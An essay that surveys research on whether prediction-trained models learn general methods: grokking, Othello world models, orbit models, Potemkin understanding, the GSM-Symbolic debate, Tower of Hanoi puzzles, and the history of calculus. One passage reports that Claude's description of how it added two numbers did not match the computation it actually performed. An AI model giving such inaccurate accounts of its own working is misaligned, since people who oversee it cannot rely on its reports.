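Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. In small models trained on a simple subject, researchers can examine the calculation itself. They have found a general method in some of these models and something narrower in others, although all learned by prediction.

### Addition on a clock

*Modular addition* works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind. The networks soon got all their training examples right but failed on new ones. After much longer training on the same examples, their accuracy on new ones often rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

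In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what changes inside a network as it learns to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions. They used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind current language models. It read two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the next token, which was the sum. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56. The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

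They found that the network adds by rotation. It turns each number *n* into the cosine and sine of an angle *wn*, where *w* is a whole number *k* of full turns divided by 113. It then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113. To read off the answer, it gives every candidate *c* a score of

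cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

On the 12-hour clock, *w* can be 30 degrees. Nine is then at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and five is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The identities give

cos w(9 + 5) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin w(9 + 5) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The values 0.5 and 0.866 are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle of two o'clock on a clock face. Candidate 2 scores 0.5² + 0.866² = 1, candidate 3 scores 0.87, and candidate 8, directly opposite 2, scores −1.

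With 113 positions, one rotation speed doesn't separate the candidates well. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. The network therefore used five speeds (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the one off by 8 gets about 1.4.

### Checking that the network uses this method

To check whether the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues compared the formula with the network's internal values. The network represented numbers mainly with six of the 56 possible speeds, and its later stages used five of those. In the middle of the network, they found ten quantities that followed the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at those five speeds. The formula accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each quantity.

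The researchers also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five speeds made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its loss by 70%. Without the ten quantities, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability. This is very strong evidence that the network uses these parts to compute its answers, because removing an incidental pattern would not have hurt its predictions.

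Nanda and colleagues then measured how much of the rotation method the network had built at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, this method grew steadily, although accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Then the memorised answers faded and accuracy jumped, so the sudden improvement came from a method the network had built gradually.

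The memorised answers faded because of *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than the rotation method does, so weight decay favours the rotation method. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. With enough training examples, the delay disappeared and the network improved on seen and unseen sums at the same time. So even a model with plenty of room to memorise may learn a general rule if the rule needs smaller weights.

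According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, this account of two competing solutions led to a correct prediction of "ungrokking". In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that a network's ability to represent this method doesn't explain why training finds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly explains this for two-layer networks. Several speeds compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights largely determine which one dominates.

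*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found traces of the method even in networks that never generalised because many of their training answers were wrong. These networks got 0.40% of sums right, but an idealised version using the angles extracted from their weights got 95.8% right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens a method that is already there. This slightly overstates the result, because the researchers supplied the clean waves that the angles went into. The failed networks had learned an essential part of the method, but not a working version of it.

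These networks were trained on answers alone, with no trigonometry or worked solutions. They still learned a procedure that wasn't in their training data, so a predictor can do more than repeat its sources. However, the network had thousands of correct answers to learn from, and its method covers only 113 symbols. It also can't explain what it does, so people who already knew trigonometry had to recognise the identities.

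### Reading and altering an Othello board

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the squares where players put their discs, such as E3 or D6. To work out which moves are legal, a reader has to keep track of every change of colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the move records of 20 million random Othello games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's most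 probable move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the model with a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to predict something from the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input). Here the probes predicted the contents of each square, and the best one was wrong about 1.7% of squares. But a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses a board. The activations may contain information that has no effect on the output, and a probe may work out some of the board itself. Even in an untrained model, probes got about three-quarters of the squares right, because the activations preserve some information about the moves.

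Li and colleagues therefore altered the board partway through the model's calculation. They adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, without changing the list of moves. If the model uses this board to choose moves, its predictions should change to the moves that are legal on the altered board. They should stay the same if the board is only a by-product.

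The predictions changed as expected. The researchers compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The model can't have remembered what follows such a position, because no game record contains one.

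Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought. The simplest kind of probe had misclassified at least 20% of squares when trained to distinguish black discs from white. It classified up to 99.6% correctly when trained instead to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong description to look for.

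From about the middle of the game, however, the model sometimes finds all the legal moves before it has finished working out the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that simpler clues may be enough by then, since a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Altering the board still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so it probably uses both the board and the simpler clues.

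The result also holds across different types of model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Orbits without gravity

The Othello board is the current *state* of a game. A world model can also include laws that explain how states change, and these may be harder to learn. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

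F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to falling objects and tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote the positions as tokens, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets didn't move.

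To test whether the model used Newton's law of gravity, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, assuming that a model that already used the law would need few examples to work out the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples of test data, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

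A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test system in the training data, so that only distance was left to account for. A simple comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities passed the same test, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner with the right variables, but the transformer had more to work out because it received only coordinates.

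Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. In one example, the value is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 units from the sun, so the inverse-square law gives about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the end of the path, where the distance is 25.6 units. Most of the models' force predictions were poor, although all three had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. This was a small test of models from mid-2025, and they may not have identified the numbers as forces.

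### Why the orbit model may have failed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to the tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for opposite sides of the solar system, so the model has to learn which intervals are close together. They found that the model Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

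They fixed this by using coordinates directly and adding random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model then predicted orbits better, but it still didn't rely on forces. Given 100 past positions, it appeared to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

They then limited the model to the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

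The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by curve-fitting alone, so the model has to supply the acceleration. The table shows how well simple probes could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from each model's activations, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Predictions further ahead |
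|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

So we can't safely conclude from Vafa and colleagues' study that transformers are unable to learn forces from orbits. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes. They didn't alter the model's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed, as the Othello researchers did with the board. Every sun in their data also had the same strength of gravity, so the model had to learn only how the pull depends on position. And they chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, which wouldn't be possible when training a model to find an unknown law.

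The last column of the table suggests a more basic reason not to expect Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so every path in their data was an exact ellipse. Newton's law couldn't predict those paths any better than Kepler's rules, so training did not favor it. The model could predict the paths without Newton's law, much as the dog runs almost the quickest path to a ball without any theory of quickest paths. If the planets had pulled noticeably on each other, fitting a fixed ellipse would have produced errors that Newton's law could correct. Neither study tried data of this kind.

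### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Large models are much harder to analyze. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose training went beyond next-token prediction. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it runs two calculations in parallel, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit.

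A rough estimate of the sum and its last digit together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Suppose the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, and the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The sum must then end in 5, and the only such number in that range is 95. Finding the last digit is addition on a clock with ten positions. A model could do this by a rule or by memorising the result for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so a method that works on new sums may still include a small memorised table.

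If someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in school, where you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. That method is correct, but Claude used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to add without such help. We therefore can't use a model's own account to tell how it solved a problem, and a wrong account doesn't mean that it had no method.

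Anthropic also altered an intermediate step, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represents Texas and then produces Austin. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model combined two facts instead of recalling one stored answer.

Anthropic based these findings about its own product on a small number of short prompts. It says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts. The missing computation matters most when Anthropic finds no sign of a calculation. For example, Claude sometimes wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number. Anthropic found no sign that it had, but the calculation could have happened in the part that the method misses.

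### When a shortcut is enough

Vafa and colleagues later tested whether models trained on Othello rely on the board in a new task. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models further on 100 labelled move lists. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to any two lists that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, transformers with and without Othello training both scored 0.70. The Othello-trained model was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves.

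In a related test, a model trained to draw the board often made mistakes, but the legal moves on its incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real one. The model had recovered only enough of the board to predict the next move.

This limits Li and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it, because a model can use a board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something else. Random labels are a severe test, since no real property of the board explains them. On the more natural task of predicting which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello got 96% right and the untrained one 75%, so a good deal of its knowledge carried over.

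Training on prediction favors a general rule when shortcuts give wrong answers on the training data, or when the rule takes less space to store than the answers. The second condition was enough in modular addition. In the orbit data, fitting ellipses left no errors that Newton's law could have corrected, so the more general law had no advantage, and more data of the same kind wouldn't have changed that.

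The same applies to the mathematics that came before calculus. If mathematicians used a separate method for each kind of curve, a model could predict their writing well by learning each method separately. Learning a general method would reduce the model's loss only if that method took less capacity to store than all the separate ones, or if it correctly predicted text that the separate methods got wrong.

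## Defining a concept and failing to apply it

Chatbot users often see a model explain something perfectly and then get it wrong a moment later. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then chose words that don't rhyme when it tried to write in that scheme. When the researchers asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

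They call such failures *potemkins*, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. If models often fail this way, a model's correct definition of the derivative is poor evidence that it can use derivatives.

### Why exams work for people

Teachers can test understanding with a handful of questions because people misunderstand most things in only a few ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has 8 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about that line exposes the mistake.

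Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. An *interpretation* of a concept is any rule *f* that sorts the relevant pieces of text into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who gets all of S right must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets all of S right but its interpretation differs from f* outside S. For example, it might say that the middle line has 7 syllables and still accept a poem with lines of 5, 9 and 4. This is possible only if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. An exam designed for people would then be unreliable for models, even if they had never seen the questions.

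### How often models misuse what they define

To measure this, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use the concept. The model had to classify examples, generate an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept (for instance, by completing a haiku with a missing part).

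| Task | Wrong answers, all seven models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification instead of 28%, because they double the error rate there so that guessing scores 1.

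A second method needs no human graders. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes a related question, answers it, and later marks its own answer. In one example, Claude correctly said that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about a stranger at a family reunion who tells you, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two of you would be third cousins, but later marked this answer wrong.

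The answer was right. The brothers are your great-grandfather and the stranger's, so you share great-great-grandparents and are third cousins. Claude applied the concept correctly but made a mistake when marking the answer. Across all the models in this test, the mark differed from the expected one 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that repeats its mistake when marking will approve its own wrong answer.

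They also had models write examples of the 32 concepts and then classify those examples. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its own examples 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, which both write out long reasoning before they answer. Despite this consistency, R1 got more than half of the editing tasks wrong.

### How much of the gap is misunderstanding

The study's central claim is that people wouldn't produce these combinations of right and wrong answers, but it didn't put the same questions to people. Its evidence is a selection of examples that the researchers judged no person would get wrong. That judgment is convincing for the rhyming example but not for the second-cousin one, because plenty of people who can define a second cousin would get the family reunion question wrong. Students also recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues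 anticipated this objection and checked what happens if a model must also classify several examples correctly before it gets credit for understanding. Its later answers improved only modestly, but there are no human results to compare this with.

Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. In game theory, the researchers asked for payoff tables with particular numbers in particular places, and a model that has the concept of a zero-sum game could still misplace a number. One condition is impossible if read literally, because it requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, and in a symmetric game every payoff of one player is also a payoff of the other. For the psychological biases, the correct classification was the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, say, naive cynicism. Six of the seven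 models classified least accurately in this area, where an answer marked wrong may sometimes be a reasonable disagreement.

Models can define a concept and still fail to apply it, but the study probably overstates how much of this failure is due to misunderstanding. The models it tested were at least a generation old by late 2026.

### School problems with new numbers

The same complaint had attracted a lot of attention in October 2024, when researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They started from GSM8K, a popular test with more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. They suspected *contamination*, meaning that the test questions and their answers were in the models' training data. To check, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, so that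 memorised answers would no longer help.

They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longest version lowers the price again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so an hour costs $18.

Each problem in another set contained a statement that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

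| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models don't really reason about such problems but try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

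### The statistical objections

The effect of new names and numbers is much less certain than it looks. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any problem of this kind, its score on a set of 100 will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so 75 and 85 would both be ordinary results. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue on these grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the variation between sets is what we should expect from models that sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

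They also found that the published example template made the sums harder than in the original problem. The original has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template allows only totals above 100 and at least 85 bouncy balls. They estimate that the small model Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, though it comes from a single template.

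In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names appear in it. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply is somewhat persuasive where only the names change, because the arithmetic stays the same. But they assume that people's performance hardly varies on such problems, and they didn't measure it.

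Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original open models, adjusting for differences in difficulty between problems. Only 8 models showed a significant change in performance. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. Larger numbers no longer hurt performance when the models wrote a short computer program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

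A test with 100 original problems is too small to detect a slight weakness, so a model may have one even if its result isn't significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues also point out that 21 of their 25 models did better on the originals than on the typical new set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If these happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would score lower on the variants.

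### When an irrelevant statement might matter

Chance can't explain the effect of the irrelevant statements, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points. Another explanation is that the models took the statements to be relevant. School problems rarely mention a number without a reason, so a solver may assume that the small kiwis should be subtracted.

The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released its problems with irrelevant statements, so the post used 945 new ones with statements written by Opus 4.6. Scores fell about as far as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the statements as truly irrelevant. For example, it accepted a discount for buying 50 or more items in a problem about fewer, but rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". On those 117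 problems, scores fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

The post concludes that Apple's findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, the 2024 model that had done badly in Apple's test, so the change came from the choice of statements, not from progress in the models. The language model used as a filter may also have rejected the statements that mislead language models. A second model kept 36% of the statements, compared with 12% for the first, but the drop disappeared on its selection too.

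Some of Apple's examples are hard to excuse as ambiguous. In one, the question is how much Liam should pay *now* for supplies that come to $291, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Nobody gave these problems to schoolchildren, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistake.

### Towers, boats and output limits

Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with puzzles that leave less room for misreading. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which, like o1, write out long working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a tester can make the puzzle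 harder by adding disks, without changing the rules.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. It began to fail at 8 disks, which take 255, and beyond a certain size none of the models solved any puzzles. They wrote less working as they approached that size, although they had plenty of room left. Adding the correct algorithm to the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve problems.

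*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replies that the study treats a limit on how much the models could write as a failure to reason. The models had to list every move and could write at most 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about 10 tokens, solving a tower of 15 disks takes about 330,000, so no model could have finished. But 8 disks take only about 2,600, so the limit doesn't explain why Claude began to fail at 8.

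Occasional slips explain it better. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake on 73% of its attempts, 255 moves on 8%, and the 1,023 moves for 10 disks almost never. This would look like a sudden collapse even though the model was equally good at every move. It would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since the model would have trouble carrying out the method, not finding it. Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves too, but the study didn't test any.

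The slips don't explain the failures on another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so failures on those versions aren't evidence about the models' abilities. But Claude also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves, and typically broke the rules after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger versions of this puzzle because they are rare online. This would fit McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do worse on rare tasks. Claude's failure with three pairs is also the clearest failure to apply stated rules in the study, though the models tested were from early 2025.

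### What a fair test of application needs

We could test whether a model that defines the derivative correctly can also use it. For example, we could tell it that the tide at a harbour was 2.0 metres high at 9:00 and 2.5 metres high at 9:20, and ask roughly how fast the water was rising at 9:10. The model can't apply the power rule because there is no formula to differentiate. The water rose 0.5 metres in 20 minutes, so the answer is about 2.5 centimetres per minute.

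The problem has to be new to the model, and changing the numbers in a textbook exercise may not be enough. Unpublished research problems meet this requirement most strictly. To control for contamination, the tester can write problems after the model's *knowledge cutoff* (the date after which no text is meant to be in its training data) and compare its scores on them with its scores on similar published problems. The numbers in both sets need to be about the same size, and giving the model a calculator would keep arithmetic mistakes from looking like misunderstanding.

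People who can define a derivative should answer the same questions as the model, under the same conditions. Their results would show which questions are ambiguous or have no answer, and how often people who understand the concept still make mistakes. For example, if a problem includes the irrelevant detail that the harbour is 12 metres deep, and a third of the people use that number, a model that uses it hasn't shown an unusual weakness.

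Finally, the tester should check whether the model's answers agree with its own definition. The rate should double if the same rise takes only ten minutes, and stay the same if the harbour is deeper. The model's explanation of the concept is a better standard for comparison than its account of how it solved the problem, since Claude's description of how it adds two numbers didn't match what it did. The tester also needs many separate problems, because a single answer could be wrong by a slip or right by luck.

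## How calculus was derived, and how a model could be tested for it

We can test whether a model can apply calculus just by giving it new problems, but testing whether it could derive calculus requires a model that has never read about it. We also need to know what was missing from the mathematics it has read. Isaac Newton worked out his version in 1665 and 1666, so the books in print by about 1665 are a natural place to start.

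### What mathematicians could read in 1665

They could already find many areas. In the third century BC, Archimedes proved a result about parabolas which, in modern symbols, makes the area under y = x² between 0 and x equal to x³/3. In 1647 Bonaventura Cavalieri extended this to every power up to the ninth, with the pattern

area under xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

John Wallis's *Arithmetica Infinitorum* (1656) applied the pattern to fractional powers too, which makes the area under √x equal to ⅔x√x. He also wanted the area of a quarter circle, which lies under √(1 − x²). He knew that the areas between 0 and 1 under the powers 0, 1 and 2 of (1 − x²) are 1, 2/3 and 8/15, and he guessed the value for the power ½. This gave him π/2 as an infinite product, 2/1 × 2/3 × 4/3 × 4/5 × 6/5 × 6/7 and so on.

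Pierre de Fermat had a method for finding maxima and tangents. To split 10 into two parts with the largest product, he compared x(10 − x) with the product when x is slightly larger, x + e. The difference is 10e − 2xe − e². Dividing by e gives 10 − 2x − e, and dropping the last term and setting the rest to zero gives x = 5. Nearly the same steps find the slope of a curve. Fermat's own account circulated in letters and did not appear in print until 1679, but Pierre Hérigone included a version in a 1642 textbook. A 1659 Latin edition of Descartes's geometry included a quicker rule by Johannes Hudde, which in this example amounts to multiplying each term by its exponent. This turns 10x − x² into 10x − 2x², which is zero only at x = 5, apart from x = 0.

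So a reader in 1665 could find areas under power curves and slopes of many curves, but mostly as separate subjects. Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor as professor at Cambridge, connected them in a geometrical theorem. He took a curve, drew a second one whose height at each point measured the area under the first, and showed how to construct the second curve's tangent from the first curve's height. Barrow lectured in the mid-1660s, and Newton may have heard him, but the lectures weren't printed until 1670. James Gregory published a similar theorem in 1668. Both theorems are therefore missing from a collection of books that stops at 1665 but included in one that runs to the end of 1670.

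### From the area back to the curve

Newton made the connection by calculation. His own example used a fractional power, but the steps are the same for x². The area up to x is x³/3. If x increases by a small amount *o*, the area becomes

(x + o)³/3 = x³/3 + x²o + xo² + o³/3

Subtracting the old area leaves the area of the thin strip between x and x + o. Dividing that by the strip's width, *o*, gives

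x² + xo + o²/3

Dropping the terms that still contain *o* leaves x², the height of the original curve. At x = 3, that height is 9. A strip starting there has an average height of 9.303 if it is 0.1 wide and 9.003 if it is 0.001 wide.

This algebra covers only x², but the area under any continuous curve grows at a rate equal to the curve's height. If the curve is rising, for example, the strip's area divided by its width lies between the curve's heights at x and x + *o*. These two heights get closer together as *o* shrinks, so the ratio approaches the height at x.

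This makes it possible to find an area by looking for an expression whose slope is the given curve. For example, Cavalieri's pattern doesn't cover x√(1 + x²), but this is the slope of (1 + x²)√(1 + x²)/3. The area under the curve from 0 to x is therefore the second expression minus its value at 0, which is 1/3. Up to x = √3, the area is 8/3 − 1/3 = 7/3.

| Step | Was it in print by 1665? |
|---|---|
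| The area under x² is x³/3 | Yes (Archimedes, Cavalieri) |
| Increase x slightly, subtract, divide, drop what is left of the increase | Yes, for curves and maxima (Fermat's method) |
| Apply those steps to a formula for an area | No, a new combination |
| Area grows at the rate of the curve's height, for curves in general | No (Gregory 1668, Barrow 1670, in geometrical form) |
| Find unknown areas by reversing the rule for slopes | No, new as a general method |

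The last part of the calculation has a logical gap, because dividing by *o* requires that it isn't zero, but dropping it afterwards treats it as zero. George Berkeley criticized this in 1734, and mathematicians didn't fully fix it until the nineteenth century. Failing a model for the same gap would be unfair, because Newton left it too.

### What Newton and Leibniz added

One result about x² isn't calculus. Newton made the method general by writing curves as endless sums of powers. Building on Wallis's guesswork, he found that

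√(1 − x²) = 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − …

and applied the area rule to each term, which gives

x − x³/6 − x⁵/40 − x⁷/112 − …

For x = 0.5, these four terms give 0.4783, which is correct to four decimal places. Wallis had needed a special argument to find the area of the whole quarter circle, whereas Newton could find the area of any part of it and treat other curves the same way.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached the same method in Paris in 1675, partly by thinking about lists of numbers. The differences between neighbours in the list 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7. These add up to 16, the last number minus the first, so adding undoes taking differences. Leibniz treated an area as a sum of very thin strips and a slope as a ratio of tiny differences, and introduced the signs ∫ for sum and *d* for difference. With rules such as d(xy) = x dy + y dx, people could find the slope of a complicated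 expression mechanically, without a new geometrical argument. He published the method in 1684, well before Newton published his.

### What two discoveries suggest

Historians now agree that Newton and Leibniz derived calculus independently. They did so within about ten years of each other, which suggests that most of the ideas they needed were already in the literature.

Newton and Leibniz could both have found calculus even if the last step was hard. If 200 people had studied the relevant books closely and each had a 1% chance of finding the general method, the chance that at least two found it would be about 60%. A model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts might therefore be doing as well as the mathematicians of the time, but a test with only one attempt would probably miss this.

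Newton's case is better evidence than Leibniz's that the books available in 1665 were enough to derive calculus from, unless Newton got the idea from Barrow in person. Leibniz had ten more years of books to read, including Barrow's, which he bought in London in 1673, though he denied owing the method to it. Both men also drew figures, tried calculations and talked to other mathematicians, so their success can't show that reading alone would have been enough.

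### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had long asked whether an AI system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would have artificial general intelligence, by which he means all the cognitive abilities that people have. Nearly everyone would fail this test, so failing it would be weak evidence that a system can't reason.

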